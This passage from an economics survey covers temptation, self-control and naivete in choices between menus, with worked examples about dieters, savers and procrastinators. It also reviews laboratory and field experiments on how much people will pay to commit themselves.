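The method requires that what is good for a person stays the same as the date moves. Lipman and Pesendorfer point out that the money experiment shows a change of mind only if people's behaviour is stationary, meaning that in a month's time they would choose between $20 immediately and $30 a month later just as they do today. Noor later argued that there are good reasons why it might not be. Someone who is short of cash this month and expects to be paid next month can sensibly choose $20 now over $30 in a month, but choose the $30 when both payments are a month further off. In a month's time she would still want to wait for the $30. Her choice about the later dates then reflects her finances next month and doesn't correct a mistake she is making today.

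Uncertainty can have the same effect. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) recommends distinguishing uncertainty from temptation by asking whether people want to precommit or keep their options open. This is sensible advice, but it again relies on a choice between menus, and people may be tempted not to commit when they make that choice.

A researcher could avoid assuming stationarity by asking the same person about the same lunch twice, once in advance and once on the day, but the person may learn something in between. Strack and Taubinsky (2021) show in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* that, for a broad class of preferences, changed choices rule out time consistency only if the person always reverses her earlier ranking of some pair of options. If a diner who plans to eat salad switches to a burger on four days out of five, she may have found out on those days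 that she was hungrier than usual. Reversals without exception are rare in the data. Strack and Taubinsky find that researchers can draw stronger conclusions when they can measure people's preferences in money.

Donaldson and Selden (1981) proved in *A Note on the Recoverability and Uniqueness of Changing Tastes* that what people buy can neither confirm nor refute the hypothesis that their tastes change, unless one substantially restricts the preferences they might have. Menus provide richer data. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) found conditions on rankings of decision problems that identify Strotz's sophisticated planner in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*.

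Mihm and Ozbek (2019), in *On the identification of changing tastes*, add a plausible restriction. People may change their tastes, but they often still prefer options that are better in some obvious respect, such as a lower price. Suppose a diner is indifferent in the morning between committing to salad and committing to fish. She is then also indifferent between either commitment and {salad, fish}, whatever she expects to order, so her lunchtime tastes cannot be inferred from her ranking of these menus. If the salad becomes a dollar cheaper, she prefers it to the fish in the morning. If she then values {cheaper salad, fish} no more than {fish}, she must expect to prefer the fish at lunchtime by more than a dollar's worth. This inference relies on her preferring to pay less at both times, however her taste in food changes.

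### Ordering for somebody else

Suppose a mother chooses a restaurant for her teenage son, who will order for himself. She wants him to eat salad but knows he will order the burger if it is on the menu. She ranks {salad} above {salad, burger} and is indifferent between {salad, burger} and {burger}. A dieter who expects to give in to temptation would rank the menus the same way, but neither the mother nor her son has a self-control problem.

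*Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion* (Higashi, Ozbek and Takeoka, 2025) studies a principal who chooses a menu, decides what information to gather and pass on, and then leaves the choice to an agent with different tastes. If the principal knows those tastes, then once the agent has the information, a menu is worth the highest u among the options the agent likes best. This is Strotz's formula, with the agent's tastes in place of the temptation ranking. If the principal is unsure of the agent's tastes, the formula becomes the one for random overwhelming temptation.

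Dekel and Lipman's theorem therefore implies that the mother's bookings could match those of someone with costly self-control, even though neither she nor her son resists anything. She only has to be unsure how strongly he will crave the burger, just as the dieter was unsure of A.

One of the axioms comes from Mihm and Ozbek, who proposed it for a single person. It requires one menu to rank at least as high as another if it leads to a better choice whatever the chooser's tastes turn out to be. Higashi and colleagues apply it to menus for which information makes no difference. When information matters, the principal may want a longer menu. For example, the mother might find out that the fish is unusually good today, tell her son, and be glad that it is available.

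*An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (Kitano and Yanagita, 2026) follows earlier work by Jakobsen in offering two readings of its model. In one, a shopper enters her budget and dietary restrictions on a website and adjusts her news feeds to limit what her future self will see. In the other, an app store restricts which apps developers may sell and which customer data they receive. In both, the later chooser may learn more than the earlier one intended. The earlier chooser, called the principal, prepares for the most harmful information that could reach the later one, so she may prefer a shorter menu because it leaves less for outside information to change.

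An observer can't tell these two readings apart from lunch orders, because a son and a future self who want the same dishes will order the same things. The observer also has to know who is ordering, because when a household books the salad bar, a member may be worried about her own appetite or someone else's.

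## Naive and partly sophisticated agents

A naive diner who is sure she will order the salad ranks menus as if burgers didn't tempt her. Her lunch order alone doesn't show that she is naive either, because a diner who foresaw ordering the burger but could not avoid it would eat the same lunch. Naivete is a wrong forecast, so an observer has to compare the menu ranking, which reflects the forecast, with the later choice.

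Saving is a good example of how little later choices reveal on their own. Ahn, Iijima and Sarver (2020), in *Naivete about Temptation and Self-Control*, find that if a tempted saver has logarithmic utility, her beliefs about her future overspending have no effect on what she spends today. A naive saver and a sophisticated one with the same actual temptation therefore spend the same share of their wealth in every period.

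Tasks that people can put off are more revealing, since doing the task today is a commitment and putting it off leaves a menu of later dates. Someone might prefer doing her taxes today to doing them the day after tomorrow, yet put them off both today and tomorrow. She must have expected to do them tomorrow, or she would have done them today. Sarver (2024) uses this argument in *Behavioral Characterizations of Naivete* to show that such procrastination implies naivete.

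### Comparing the menu with the meal

Ahn, Iijima and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural Characterizations of Naivete for Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, give a definition for agents who always yield to temptation, and so care about a menu only because of what they will get from it. Write C(A) for the option that the agent will actually choose from menu A. She is

- sophisticated if A ~ {C(A)} for every menu A
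- naive if A ≽ {C(A)} for every menu A

Under this definition, sophistication is the limiting case of naivete. An agent is strictly naive if she values at least one menu more than what she will get from it. The definition doesn't depend on discount rates or any particular formula for utility.

In the Strotz case, we can describe the agent's forecast by a third utility v̂, the temptation ranking she expects to have. Apart from a degenerate case in which v is the exact reverse of u, she is naive when v̂ is a weighted average of u and v, up to a change of scale. Suppose u and v both rank salad above soup. She will then order the salad, so if she is naive, {salad, soup} ≽ {salad} ≻ {soup}, which means she must expect to order it. Her forecast must therefore agree with u and v wherever they agree, and only a weighted average does that. A diner who expects to crave cake but actually craves crisps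 does not count as naive under this definition.

Here is a forecast for a dieter who always yields, with a weight of 0.7 on u:

| | u | v | v̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 4 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Fish | 2 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Burger | 1 | 4 | 1.9 |

She expects to order salad whenever it is available, so {salad, fish} and {salad, burger} are each worth 4 to her in the morning. In fact she will eat the fish from the first menu, which gives her 2, and the burger from the second, which gives her 1. She does correctly expect to choose the burger over the fish.

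If her choices vary from day to day, the definition compares the menu with a lottery that gives her each dish as often as she would choose it. For the diner who never resists and eats fish from {salad, fish} half the time, the matching lottery, {½ salad + ½ fish}, is worth 3. If she thinks she will eat salad on three days out of four, she values the menu at 3.5 and prefers it even to a lottery with a 70% chance of salad.

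Le Yaouanq (2015), in *Anticipating preference reversals*, shows how to measure this. The experimenter raises the chance of the better option until the subject is indifferent between the lottery and the menu, then compares that chance with how often the subject later chooses the better option. This diner is indifferent when the chance is 75%, but later chooses the better option 50% of the time.

Le Yaouanq tried the method on forgetfulness, where there is little doubt about what people want. Participants could win a prize on each of ten days by remembering to log in to a website. Beforehand, they said what chance of winning the prize, with no need to log in, they would accept instead. 56% overestimated how likely they were to remember, 29% were about right and 15% were too pessimistic. Most had some idea that they would forget. It is less clear how far this carries over to temptation, since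 forgetting a task is a different problem from being tempted.

### Half the burger's pull

Comparing the menu with the meal fails when resisting temptation takes effort. Gul and Pesendorfer's dieter knows she will order salad from {salad, fish}, but she values that menu at 3 and {salad} at 4 because turning down the fish takes effort. By the definition above, she is neither sophisticated nor naive, even though she predicts her choice perfectly.

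In the 2020 paper, Ahn and colleagues look instead at what adding an option does to a menu. Take any two options with {a} ≻ {b}. The agent is sophisticated if

{a, b} ≻ {b} exactly when she will choose a from {a, b}

and naive if the implication holds in one direction only has to hold, from the choice to the ranking: whenever she will choose a, she ranks {a, b} above {b}. A naive agent may therefore expect to choose the better option and then not do so, but she never makes the opposite mistake.

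Now suppose the dieter underestimates her cravings by half. Her u and v are as before, but in the morning she expects v to be 0 for salad, 0.5 for fish and 2 for the burger.

| Menu | She expects to eat | She values it at | She eats | It is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {salad, fish} | Salad | 3.5 | Salad | 3 |
| {salad, burger} | Salad | 2 | Burger | 1 |
| {fish, burger} | Burger | 1 | Burger | 1 |
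| {salad, fish, burger} | Salad | 2 | Burger | 1 |

She expects to resist the burger at a self-control cost of 2, so she values {salad, burger} at 4 − 2 = 2. At lunchtime the cost turns out to be 4, so she yields and gets 1. Since {salad} is worth 4, she will give up at most 2 units to have the burger removed, although removing it is actually worth 3. If choosing the salad bar means giving up 2.5 units, she turns it down and ends up with 1 instead of 4 − 2.5 = 1.5.

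At any price below 2 she books the salad bar to avoid the effort of resisting temptation, but she is wrong to think that she would resist. So paying for commitment does not show that a person predicts her own choices correctly.

The older definition would not count her as naive, because she values {salad, fish} at 3.5 and will eat a salad worth 4, but the newer one does. Apart from some extreme cases, an agent who fits the self-control formula is naive in the newer sense exactly when u + v̂ is a weighted average of u and u + v, up to scale. Her v̂ is half of v, so u + v̂ is exactly midway between the two. Paul Heidhues and Botond Kőszegi had already studied agents like her, who know what will tempt them but misjudge how strongly.

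The condition restricts what she expects to choose, but she can still be wrong in some ways about what she will crave. Suppose she expects her temptation utility to be (v − u)/3 instead of v. She then makes the same forecasts about her lunches as the dieter in the table. But add a soup with a u of 3 and a v of −0.5. The soup is worse than the salad and less tempting, yet she expects it to be more tempting and would give up a sixth of a unit of utility to have it removed. She is therefore too pessimistic about how the soup will tempt her, even though she is too optimistic about what she will do when she sees a burger.

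The newer definition also works for Strotz's agents, where it agrees with the older one, and for Noor and Takeoka's rising costs of resistance, but not for random choice. Ahn and colleagues report that no definition can cover both random choice and self-control, and Dekel and Lipman's diners help to explain why. Suppose a diner values {salad, fish} at 3 and eats the fish half the time. Her forecast was right if she expected never to resist, but wrong if she expected always to resist, at a cost of 1. Both beliefs rank every menu the same way, so we can't tell which she held, even from her bookings and lunches together.

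### Who is more naive?

For agents who always yield to temptation, Ahn and colleagues call one person more naive than another if she turns down every beneficial commitment that the other turns down. For agents with self-control, they compare mistaken forecasts. The more naive person wrongly expects to choose the better option from every pair where the other makes the same mistake.

A dieter who expects to feel only a quarter of the burger's pull is more naive than one who expects to feel half. Both wrongly expect to choose the salad over the burger, but the more naive dieter also wrongly expects to choose the fish over the burger. She values {salad, burger} at 3, so she would give up only 1 unit for the salad bar.

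Applied work usually describes naivete with a discount parameter. In quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a person multiplies all later utility by β. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin extended this model by letting her expect to use a different value, β̂, in future. She is sophisticated if β̂ = β, completely naive if β̂ = 1, and partly naive in between. The menu-based definition of naivete gives the same condition, β̂ ≥ β.

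Sarver shows that the gap β̂ − β can be a misleading measure of how naive an agent is. Suppose two people each have $100. Each can lock it away at 2% interest, or keep it in an open account at 3% and decide later whether to spend it immediately.

| | β | β̂ | Expects to | Chooses | Ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First saver | 0 | 0.9 | Spend it | Locked account | $102 |
| Second saver | 0.9 | 0.98 | Save it | Open account | $100 |

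Both would spend the money at once if they could. The first saver has a gap of 0.9 and the second a gap of 0.08, but the first knows enough to protect herself in this problem. Under the definition, the first is more naive only if β̂₁ ≥ β̂₂ ≥ β₂ ≥ β₁, or if the second is sophisticated. These two savers can't be ranked, which seems right because the second does better in other problems.

One could also compare how much people overvalue menus. When choices are not random, this gives the same ordering. When choices are random, turning down more commitments implies greater overvaluation, but the reverse does not hold.

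A firm can profit when customers overvalue its contracts. In an example that Sarver adapts from DellaVigna and Malmendier, a gym visit costs the gym $6 and gives the customer a later health benefit worth $10. Suppose the customer has a β of 0.5 and a β̂ of 0.8, and the gym charges a membership fee of $4.90 plus $5.10 per visit. She signs up because she expects to go and break even. On the day of the visit, the benefit feels worth only $5 to her, less than the $5.10 charge, so she stays at home. The gym keeps her $4.90 membership fee, which is more than the $4 it would have made if she had come.

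Misjudging β and misjudging the strength of temptation can have the same effect. In Krusell, Kuruşçu and Smith's model, a saver with a β of 0.7 and a temptation of strength 1 behaves as if she multiplied future utility by 0.85. If she thinks the temptation is half as strong, she expects to multiply future utility by 0.9, as she would if she judged the strength correctly but thought her β was 0.8. Ahn and colleagues use this combined factor to define naivete over an infinite horizon. They also let the agent's forecast improve with experience, but she doesn't anticipate the improvement, so each period she is sure her current view of herself is final.

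### Options she values and never takes

A person may value an option she never takes, even if she correctly predicts that she won't take it. Lipman and Pesendorfer cite the gym members in DellaVigna and Malmendier's study, who paid $70 a month and went about four times, so each visit cost them roughly $17 when they could have paid $10. They spent an average of $187 on unused membership before cancelling. Some may have expected to go, and others may have been perfectionists in Kopylov's sense.

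The perfectionist can refuse a commitment that would clearly help her. In an example from Lipman and Pesendorfer, someone who will take $100 at once over $110 a day later can commit in advance to receiving $105 on the later day. With a perfectionism of k, the commitment is worth 105 + 105k to her, and keeping the choice open is worth 100 + 110k. If k is above 1, she keeps the choice open and then takes the $100. Lipman and Pesendorfer call this self-deception, and note that one could also call her partly naive. Her choices count as naive under the definitions above, which assume that an option she never takes can't make her better off.

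In *Commitments and Weak Resolve*, Kopylov and Noor (2016) model self-deception that affects the choice of menu itself. They describe a gambler who would rather see a film than gamble heavily. On the evening, she tells herself that a little recreational gambling is fine, or that she can easily stop, and goes to the casino, where she gambles heavily as usual. The harmless options help her justify the trip, which she would not make if heavy gambling were the only option.

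Their model has three dates. At the first, the agent sees clearly and chooses which menus will be available. At the second, she chooses a menu while her self-talk tempts her. At the third, she chooses from it. One version of the model ranks menus at the second date by

U(A) + [the highest u in A] + [the highest v in A]

where U(A) is the value from the self-control formula. The second term represents good intentions, because it counts the best dish as though she were sure to eat it, and the third is the pull of the most tempting one. The dieter's bookings then look like this:

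| Menu | U | Highest u | Highest v | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {salad} | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| {burger} | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| {salad, burger} | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |

She would book the salad bar over a burger bar, but if she can book a restaurant that serves both, she does, and then eats the burger. Unlike a naive dieter, she foresees this at the first date. If she will have to choose between the menus {salad} and {salad, burger}, she values her prospects at 1, so she would give up 3 units to have the salad bar booked for her.

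If the choice were between {salad} and {burger}, her prospects would be worth 3, because she would book the salad bar after a struggle that lowers her utility by 1. She is better off if restaurants with burgers serve nothing healthy. *Self-Deception and Choice* (Kopylov and Noor, 2009), which presents an earlier version of the model, suggests that this is a reason for zoning laws that keep casinos apart from other entertainment. A naive dieter has no such reason, in advance, to want salads and burgers kept apart.

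### Penalties too small to work

Most real commitments penalize giving in but still allow it. A partly naive person can therefore make a commitment that is too weak. Suppose a saver plans to deposit $10, which will be worth $12 to her later. Her β is 0.5, so on the day of the deposit the $12 will feel like $6, and she will make the deposit only if missing it costs her at least $4. If she thinks her β is 0.8, she expects the $12 to feel like $9.60 and believes a penalty of 40 cents would be enough. She doesn't want to set it much higher, because illness or a lost job might force her to pay it. She sets it at $1 to be safe, then misses the deposit and loses the dollar.

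A sophisticated saver would set the penalty at $4 and gain $2. A completely naive one would expect to save without a penalty, and would lose nothing when she failed to save. The partly naive saver ends up worse off than the completely naive one, even though she knows herself better.

John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, found something like this in a field experiment with low-income people in the Philippines. John offered a randomly chosen part of a sample of 913 a savings account with regular instalments, and clients chose their own savings plan and penalty for default. The account raised bank savings substantially on average, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money. John suggests that they chose penalties too low to overcome their self-control problems. An earlier post with the same title, written under John's former name, Hofmann, points to similar losses among smokers who had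 staked their savings on quitting. Of those who accepted the contract, 66% failed to quit and lost the money.

A client can default without having misjudged herself. Some clients will have lost income unexpectedly, and Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini's dieter, who can't predict how strong her craving will be, often regrets a booking that was the best she could make. But clients who foresaw the risk correctly should gain from such contracts on average. If most of them lost money, the group could probably come out ahead only if those who kept to the plan gained a great deal.

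Kopylov and Noor offer another reason why people might break commitments that were worth making. They cite a survey in which only 12% of people kept any of their New Year's resolutions. In one of their examples, someone promises herself a full workout and sets a penalty of 15 for doing anything less. Without the promise she would stay on the couch, which is worth 0 to her. With it she goes to the gym, does light exercise worth 20, and incurs the penalty. She knows from the start that she will break the promise, but making it still leaves her 5 better off.

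## Laboratory tests of menu rankings

In a laboratory, experimenters can ask people which menu they want and then give some of them a different one. This is informative only if something in the laboratory tempts the subjects. Chocolate tempts only those who like it and think they shouldn't eat it. Television and the internet are weak temptations during an hour-long session, because subjects can have both at home afterwards.

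Subjects also need a reason to rank the menus truthfully. If they always received their favourite, they would have no reason to rank the others carefully, and those who asked for commitment would never face the temptation. A lottery solves both problems by giving every menu some chance of being drawn and higher-ranked menus a better chance. This relies on a weak form of independence, which requires that a subject who prefers one menu to another also prefers a lottery that makes the first more likely.

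Ties are harder to detect than strict preferences, because a subject who is indifferent between two menus loses nothing by ranking one above the other. But experimenters need to detect ties to distinguish overwhelming temptation from resistible temptation. They usually charge a small price for expressing a strict preference and treat anyone who won't pay as indifferent, which misclassifies some weak but genuine preferences as ties.

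### A story that cost two dollars

The temptation in Toussaert's experiment was gossip. Each of 120 subjects at New York University spent ten minutes writing about a strange or incredible event from their life. An assistant picked the most entertaining story, and the experimenter opened the envelope in front of everyone and looked surprised.

The subjects then learned about a dull task. For up to an hour they would watch a four-digit number that changed every second. At five random moments they would be asked to type the last number they had seen, earning $2 for each correct answer. Anyone who read the winning story during the task would be paid for only four of the five prompts. Since the prompts came without warning, even thinking about the story could make a subject miss a number and lose money.

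Subjects ranked three menus and could give two or more the same rank. With {no story}, the screen had no box for the code that unlocked the story. With {story}, the subject was certain to see the story. The flexible menu, {no story, story}, let her decide during the task whether to see it. After ranking them, each subject had a 50% chance of getting the flexible menu regardless of her ranking. Otherwise, if her ranking had no ties, she had a 50% chance of getting her top menu, a 30% chance of getting her second and a 20% chance of getting her last.

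Toussaert tested for ties by asking subjects whether they would give up between 1 and 50 cents to get a menu instead of the one they ranked just below it. For 53 randomly chosen subjects, the question was instead whether they would do one to ten extra minutes of the task. The results were similar, as subjects accepted the trade in 70% of the comparisons involving money and 75% of those involving time.

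Toussaert also needed to know what subjects expected to do with the flexible menu. Paying people for correct predictions about themselves gives them a reason to make the predictions come true, so each subject instead guessed what somebody with the same ranking would choose, and could earn $2 for a correct guess. Subjects also said, without payment, how likely they were to read the story themselves. Excluding 18 subjects who were unsure about themselves, the two answers agreed for 89% of subjects.

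The table shows the share of subjects with each of the main rankings. The stricter count treats two menus as tied unless the subject would pay for the better one. The last column covers subjects who got the flexible menu, grouped by their original ranking.

| Menu ranking | First count | Stricter count | Read the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| {no story} ≻ flexible ≻ {story} | 35.8% | 23.3% | 1 of 27 |
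| {no story} ≻ flexible ~ {story} | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0 of 2 |
| {no story} ~ flexible ≻ {story} | 9.2% | 30.0% | 1 of 8 |
| flexible ≻ {no story} ≻ {story} | 20.8% | 10.8% | 2 of 21 |
| {no story} ≻ {story} ≻ flexible | 6.7% | 8.3% | 2 of 6 |

Three menus can be ranked in 13 ways if ties are allowed, so a subject choosing at random would pick any given ranking 7.7% of the time. The ranking for resistible temptation was far more common than that on either count. The ranking for overwhelming temptation, the only kind in Strotz's model, appeared less often than random choice would produce. Almost every clear sign that people wanted to be saved from a choice they expected to make was also rarer than chance.

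The stricter count reclassifies many subjects. Half of them gave at least one answer about payment that did not match their ranking. Most of these mismatches could reflect indifference, since a subject who doesn't care which of two menus she gets may rank them in either order. But 16 subjects ranked two menus as tied and then offered to pay for one of them, which is harder to explain.

Of the 87 subjects who got the flexible menu, 16 read the story. Only one of the 27 subjects with the ranking for resistible temptation did so, compared with a quarter of the others. On the stricter count, it was one in 16 compared with 21%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other subjects predicted their own behavior less accurately. Nearly half of those who read the story had expected not to.

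Resisting temptation may also have hurt performance on the task. Of the subjects with {no story}, 52% got all five answers right, compared with only 32% of those with the flexible menu. Part of this gap may be because people who wanted {no story} were more likely to get it and were better at the task. Adjusting for that leaves a gap of 19 percentage points, which is only marginally significant.

### Effort or the occasional lapse

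Dekel and Lipman showed that a person who never resists temptation can rank menus the same way as someone who does, if she is unsure how strong her craving will be. Toussaert's data on expectations are evidence against this explanation. Of the 43 subjects with the ranking for resistible temptation, only one guessed that a similar person would read the story. Still, 15 of the 43 did not call it "very unlikely" that they would read it themselves, so some may have thought they could give in.

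If fear of a lapse caused the demand for commitment, these 15 subjects should have offered more for {no story} than the others. They offered 13 cents on average, while the others offered 15. Curiosity made more difference. Subjects with some interest in the story offered 20 cents, and those with none offered 7. The link with curiosity remained when Toussaert controlled for expectations, as costly self-control would predict.

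In principle, we could also use the size of the offers to estimate how often subjects expected to yield. For somebody who never resists temptation, the flexible menu is a gamble between the two commitments, and the more often she expects to yield, the closer its value is to that of {story}. The 43 subjects offered an average of 14 cents to get {no story} instead of the flexible menu, and 31 cents to get the flexible menu instead of {story}. Taken at face value, this implies a 31% chance of yielding (14 ÷ 45), so we would expect about eight of the 27 who faced the choice to have read the story.

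But subjects could offer at most 50 cents, and reading the story could cost them $2, so some may have valued the second step at much more than they could offer. If it was worth $1.80, the implied chance of yielding falls to 7%, and one reader among 27 is unsurprising. Toussaert's estimate of what subjects expected to lose by facing the choice was also close to their average offer. The two were unrelated across subjects, but the sample was too small to rule out a strong relationship. The evidence therefore favours effort over lapses but doesn't rule lapses out.

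It also does not rule out mild regret. A curious subject who sticks to the task may regret passing up the story, and she avoids that regret if she never had the option. Sarver's model would then predict the same ranking, choice and effect of curiosity.

The whole experiment also took place within two hours, in a room with no other distraction and an explicit price for giving in. Toussaert suggests that these conditions may have made it easier for people to foresee their choices and stick to them. In a companion study, people in a weight-loss challenge ranked lunch reimbursements covering different foods. The distribution of rankings was similar, but Toussaert did not observe what they ate. *Multidimensional Temptation*, a field study registered in 2025, was designed to record food choices as well. It planned to have about 400 students rank menus on a food-ordering platform and put money values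 on them, then order five meals from a version assigned at random.

### An envelope that few people opened

Roy-Chowdhury (2023), in *Temptation to Consume Information*, used Toussaert's method with a larger sample and a longer delay. The study took place online in two sessions at least a day apart, and 662 American residents ranked the menus. In the first session, participants could take a $4 bonus. For 15% of them, taking it would reduce a donation to charity by $15, but they did not know whether they were in that group. Nine in ten took the bonus.

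The temptation was to find out whether the charity had lost money because of the participant. In the second session, participants could pay between 25 cents and $1 to open a virtual envelope containing the answer. The information had no practical use because the decision was final. The three menus were to have no envelope, to have it opened automatically, or to be asked next time whether to open it.

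Roy-Chowdhury made participants confirm each strict preference by repeating a tedious slider exercise, and treated those who declined as indifferent. Even so, 38.4% strictly ranked committing to no envelope first, being asked second and committing to an envelope last. Another 10.7% also ranked no envelope first but were indifferent between the other two menus. Fewer than half of the 38.4%, or 16% of the whole sample, would also pay money to keep their first choice from being swapped with their second.

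Of the 29 people in the group with the tie who had to choose, 27 left the envelope shut, even though the group looks like Strotz's case. The method probably created many of these ties. A participant's ranking could never give her the menu she placed last and had only a 10% chance of giving her the one she placed second, so the order of those two menus was hardly worth a round of sliders. Roy-Chowdhury therefore treats this group as people who expect either to struggle hard against temptation or to probably give in.

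Of the 105 people with the main ranking who had to choose, two opened the envelope. Roy-Chowdhury timed the choices to measure how much people struggled. This group took 13 seconds on average, while the group with the tie took 18. But people whose ranking showed no temptation took nearly 16 seconds, and those who wanted flexibility took between 17 and 26, so a long pause may reflect indecision as much as effort. A comparison among the tempted participants is more persuasive, because those who took ten seconds longer had offered about 70% more, a day earlier, to avoid being asked.

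Of the participants who explained in writing why they didn't want to be asked, about half mentioned the unpleasantness of the decision and half the risk of opening the envelope. Several added that the question would prolong their guilt about the bonus. This reason need not involve temptation, because someone with no wish to look inside the envelope may still prefer that nobody mention it. The 49% who ranked having no envelope strictly first therefore probably include some who weren't tempted.

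### Adding up numbers for forty cents

Other experiments found much less demand for smaller menus. Dean and McNeill hired workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to add pairs of three-digit numbers. The Low contract paid 20 cents for 20 correct sums, the High contract paid 40 cents for 50, and the Flex contract offered both targets. Workers tried all three and then chose between pairs of contracts, with side payments that showed how strong their preferences were.

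Nearly half of the 239 workers made choices that suggested they weren't paying attention, such as passing up 50 cents for a contract worth less. Among the remaining 124, 35% strictly preferred Flex to both alternatives. Only seven (6%) wanted a smaller menu, which is less demand for commitment than random answers would have produced.

This result is weaker evidence about temptation than it seems. Under every contract, a worker could stop at any time and earn nothing. If idleness is the strongest temptation, every menu already included it, so adding a target could not make any menu more tempting. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula then predicts that nobody will want commitment. Removing the 20-sum target also would not have forced a lazy worker to do 50 sums. Under the High contract, 45 of the 124 workers did too little to earn anything, compared with 17 under Flex.

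The demand for flexibility is more informative, because workers who would pay for an additional target were more likely to use it. Of those who would pay to add the low target to the High contract, 37% used it when assigned Flex, compared with 9% of the others. For the high target added to the Low contract, the figures were 77% and 42%. Workers were probably not worried about running out of time, as few came close to the 15-minute limit.

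Dean and McNeill also created uncertainty deliberately, in a second experiment with 61 attentive workers. When a draw set the high target at either 30 or 70 sums after the workers had chosen a contract, 41% wanted flexibility. When they knew the target in advance, 23% wanted it if the target was 30 sums and 16% if it was 70.

### Cheating, and the framing of menus

Caliari and Soraperra (2025), in *Dishonesty*, tested Gul and Pesendorfer's model with opportunities to cheat, which seem likely to tempt people because many think cheating is wrong but are drawn to it anyway. Only 5% of participants would pay to avoid such an opportunity. Half sought one out and cheated, and another 40% did not seek one out but stayed honest when they faced one.

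Nine in ten people therefore did what their earlier choice suggested they would, so few can have been naive. Few seem to have been tempted either, since most of those who cheated seem to have wanted to, and most of the honest ones didn't need protection. Toussaert's subjects were just as good at resisting, but many of them would pay to avoid having to resist. The share of people with a self-control problem evidently depends on the options they are offered, so none of these percentages describes a fixed fraction of the population.

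Lin and Hey studied two-stage decisions in which people might want either protection from temptation or flexibility, and found that both the composition and the framing of the menus affected which one people chose. Toussaert ran a simple test for framing effects by listing the menus in two different orders, and found no significant difference in the rankings. Changing the wording might have a larger effect, since "Do not generate the envelope at all" sounds more final than a description of a restaurant without burgers.

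### How often the flexible menu falls in between

These experiments can also be used to check set betweenness directly. The next table adds up the rankings that satisfy it. Some entries are ranges or bounds because Toussaert groups the rarest rankings together, and Dean and McNeill group together everyone who wanted a smaller menu.

| Experiment | Satisfies set betweenness | Combined menu above both | Combined menu below both |
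|---|---|---|---|
| Toussaert, first count | 52–59% | 34% | At least 7% |
| Toussaert, stricter count | 69–75% | At least 17% | At least 8% |
| Roy-Chowdhury | 78% | 18% | 4% |
| Dean and McNeill | 51–56% | 35% | At most 6% |

The remaining 9% of Dean and McNeill's workers had preferences that formed a cycle. Toussaert and Roy-Chowdhury could not have found such people, because a subject who numbers three menus from 1 to 3 cannot report a cycle.

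Seven of the 13 possible rankings satisfy set betweenness, so random answers would satisfy it 54% of the time. On Toussaert's first count, subjects satisfied the axiom about as often as chance would predict, even though the ranking that signals self-control was nearly five times as common as it would be by chance. The stricter count and Roy-Chowdhury's figures are more favorable to the axiom, but both treat weak preferences as ties, which set betweenness allows, so part of the improvement comes from the counting method.

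The axiom probably describes between half and four fifths of people in these settings. Most of the exceptions want flexibility, and few have the guilt ranking. The broader temptation model of Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini can't describe people who want flexibility either, so describing everyone here requires the general form with positive and negative states.

These experiments were an easy test of set betweenness because Toussaert and Roy-Chowdhury each offered only two options, to read or not to read. The dieter who finds two snacks worse than one, and the one who is glad to see frozen yogurt next to the ice cream, violate the axiom only when there is a third option. Either of them could have taken part in these experiments and appeared to fit Gul and Pesendorfer's model perfectly.

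## How much people pay to commit, and how much of it is error

Few studies of commitment collect a full ranking of menus. Most offer people one commitment, such as a locked account, and count how many accept. Those who accept may expect temptation, be indifferent, or have misjudged the offer. Charging a small price should at least remove the indifferent ones.

In Casari (2009), *Pre-commitment and flexibility in a time decision experiment*, subjects chose between $100 in two days and $110 after a longer wait, and between the same sums further in the future. Lipman and Pesendorfer report that 65% reversed their preference, taking the $100 only when it was two days away. Of these, 61.5% would commit in advance to the distant $110. When committing reduced the payment to $108, only 17.9% did so.

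Casari takes the widespread demand for commitment as evidence that people's preferences change, because people who were only uncertain should want to decide late. Acceptance of the free offer is weak evidence for this, since a subject who is sure she will wait for the $110 loses nothing by accepting. The drop in demand at $2 is also ambiguous, because a subject who would wait for $110 but not for $108 may expect to be tempted and still sensibly refuse to pay.

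Demand for commitment fell even faster as the price rose in *Working over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2015), an experiment in which subjects divided real work tasks between dates. When a binding commitment was free, 59% took it, but almost nobody would pay 25 cents for it. Subjects whose choices showed more present bias were more likely to want it.

In a field experiment in the Philippines, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered bank customers an account that blocked withdrawals until a chosen date or until savings reached a chosen amount. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account. About 28% took it, and savings rose compared with a control group. Women who reversed their choices between earlier and later rewards were more likely to open the account, but the relationship was not statistically significant among men. A locked account can also keep money away from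 a spouse or relatives, so some customers may have wanted protection from other people's spending.

Some people will pay to commit. In Frank Schilbach's experiment on alcohol in India, between 31% and 55% of participants chose to be paid only if they stayed sober, although they could have had the money unconditionally. Demand did not fall sharply when commitment cost them money.

### A deadline that costs more than procrastination

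Laibson (2015) observes in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* that markets sell very little commitment. Even stickK, a company that offers commitment contracts, was founded by two economists and a student. His explanation is that a person can know she procrastinates and still be right to refuse a deadline.

Suppose someone has an hour-long chore, and each day of delay costs her $5. The cost of the hour varies from day to day, with every amount from $0 to $40 equally likely, and she learns each day's cost only that morning. Her β, the weight she gives future costs relative to today's, is 0.7. She can commit in advance to doing the chore on the first day, whatever it costs. The deadline can't depend on how busy she turns out to be, because nobody else can verify that.

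With the deadline, the chore costs her $20 on average. Without it, she waits for a day when the hour costs less than about $14.70, which happens on 37% of days. Her average total cost is about $16, including the cost of delay. A perfectly patient person would accept any day below $20 and face an average total of $15, so procrastination costs her about $1. The deadline would cost her $4 more than being free to wait.

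The deadline becomes useful if her days are more alike:

| Cost of the hour | With deadline | Patient person, no deadline | β = 0.7, no deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $40 | $20 | $15 | $16 |
| $15 to $25 | $20 | $20 | $23 |

In the second row, the deadline saves her about $3. She would still refuse it if arranging it cost $5, Laibson's rough estimate of the fees and trouble involved.

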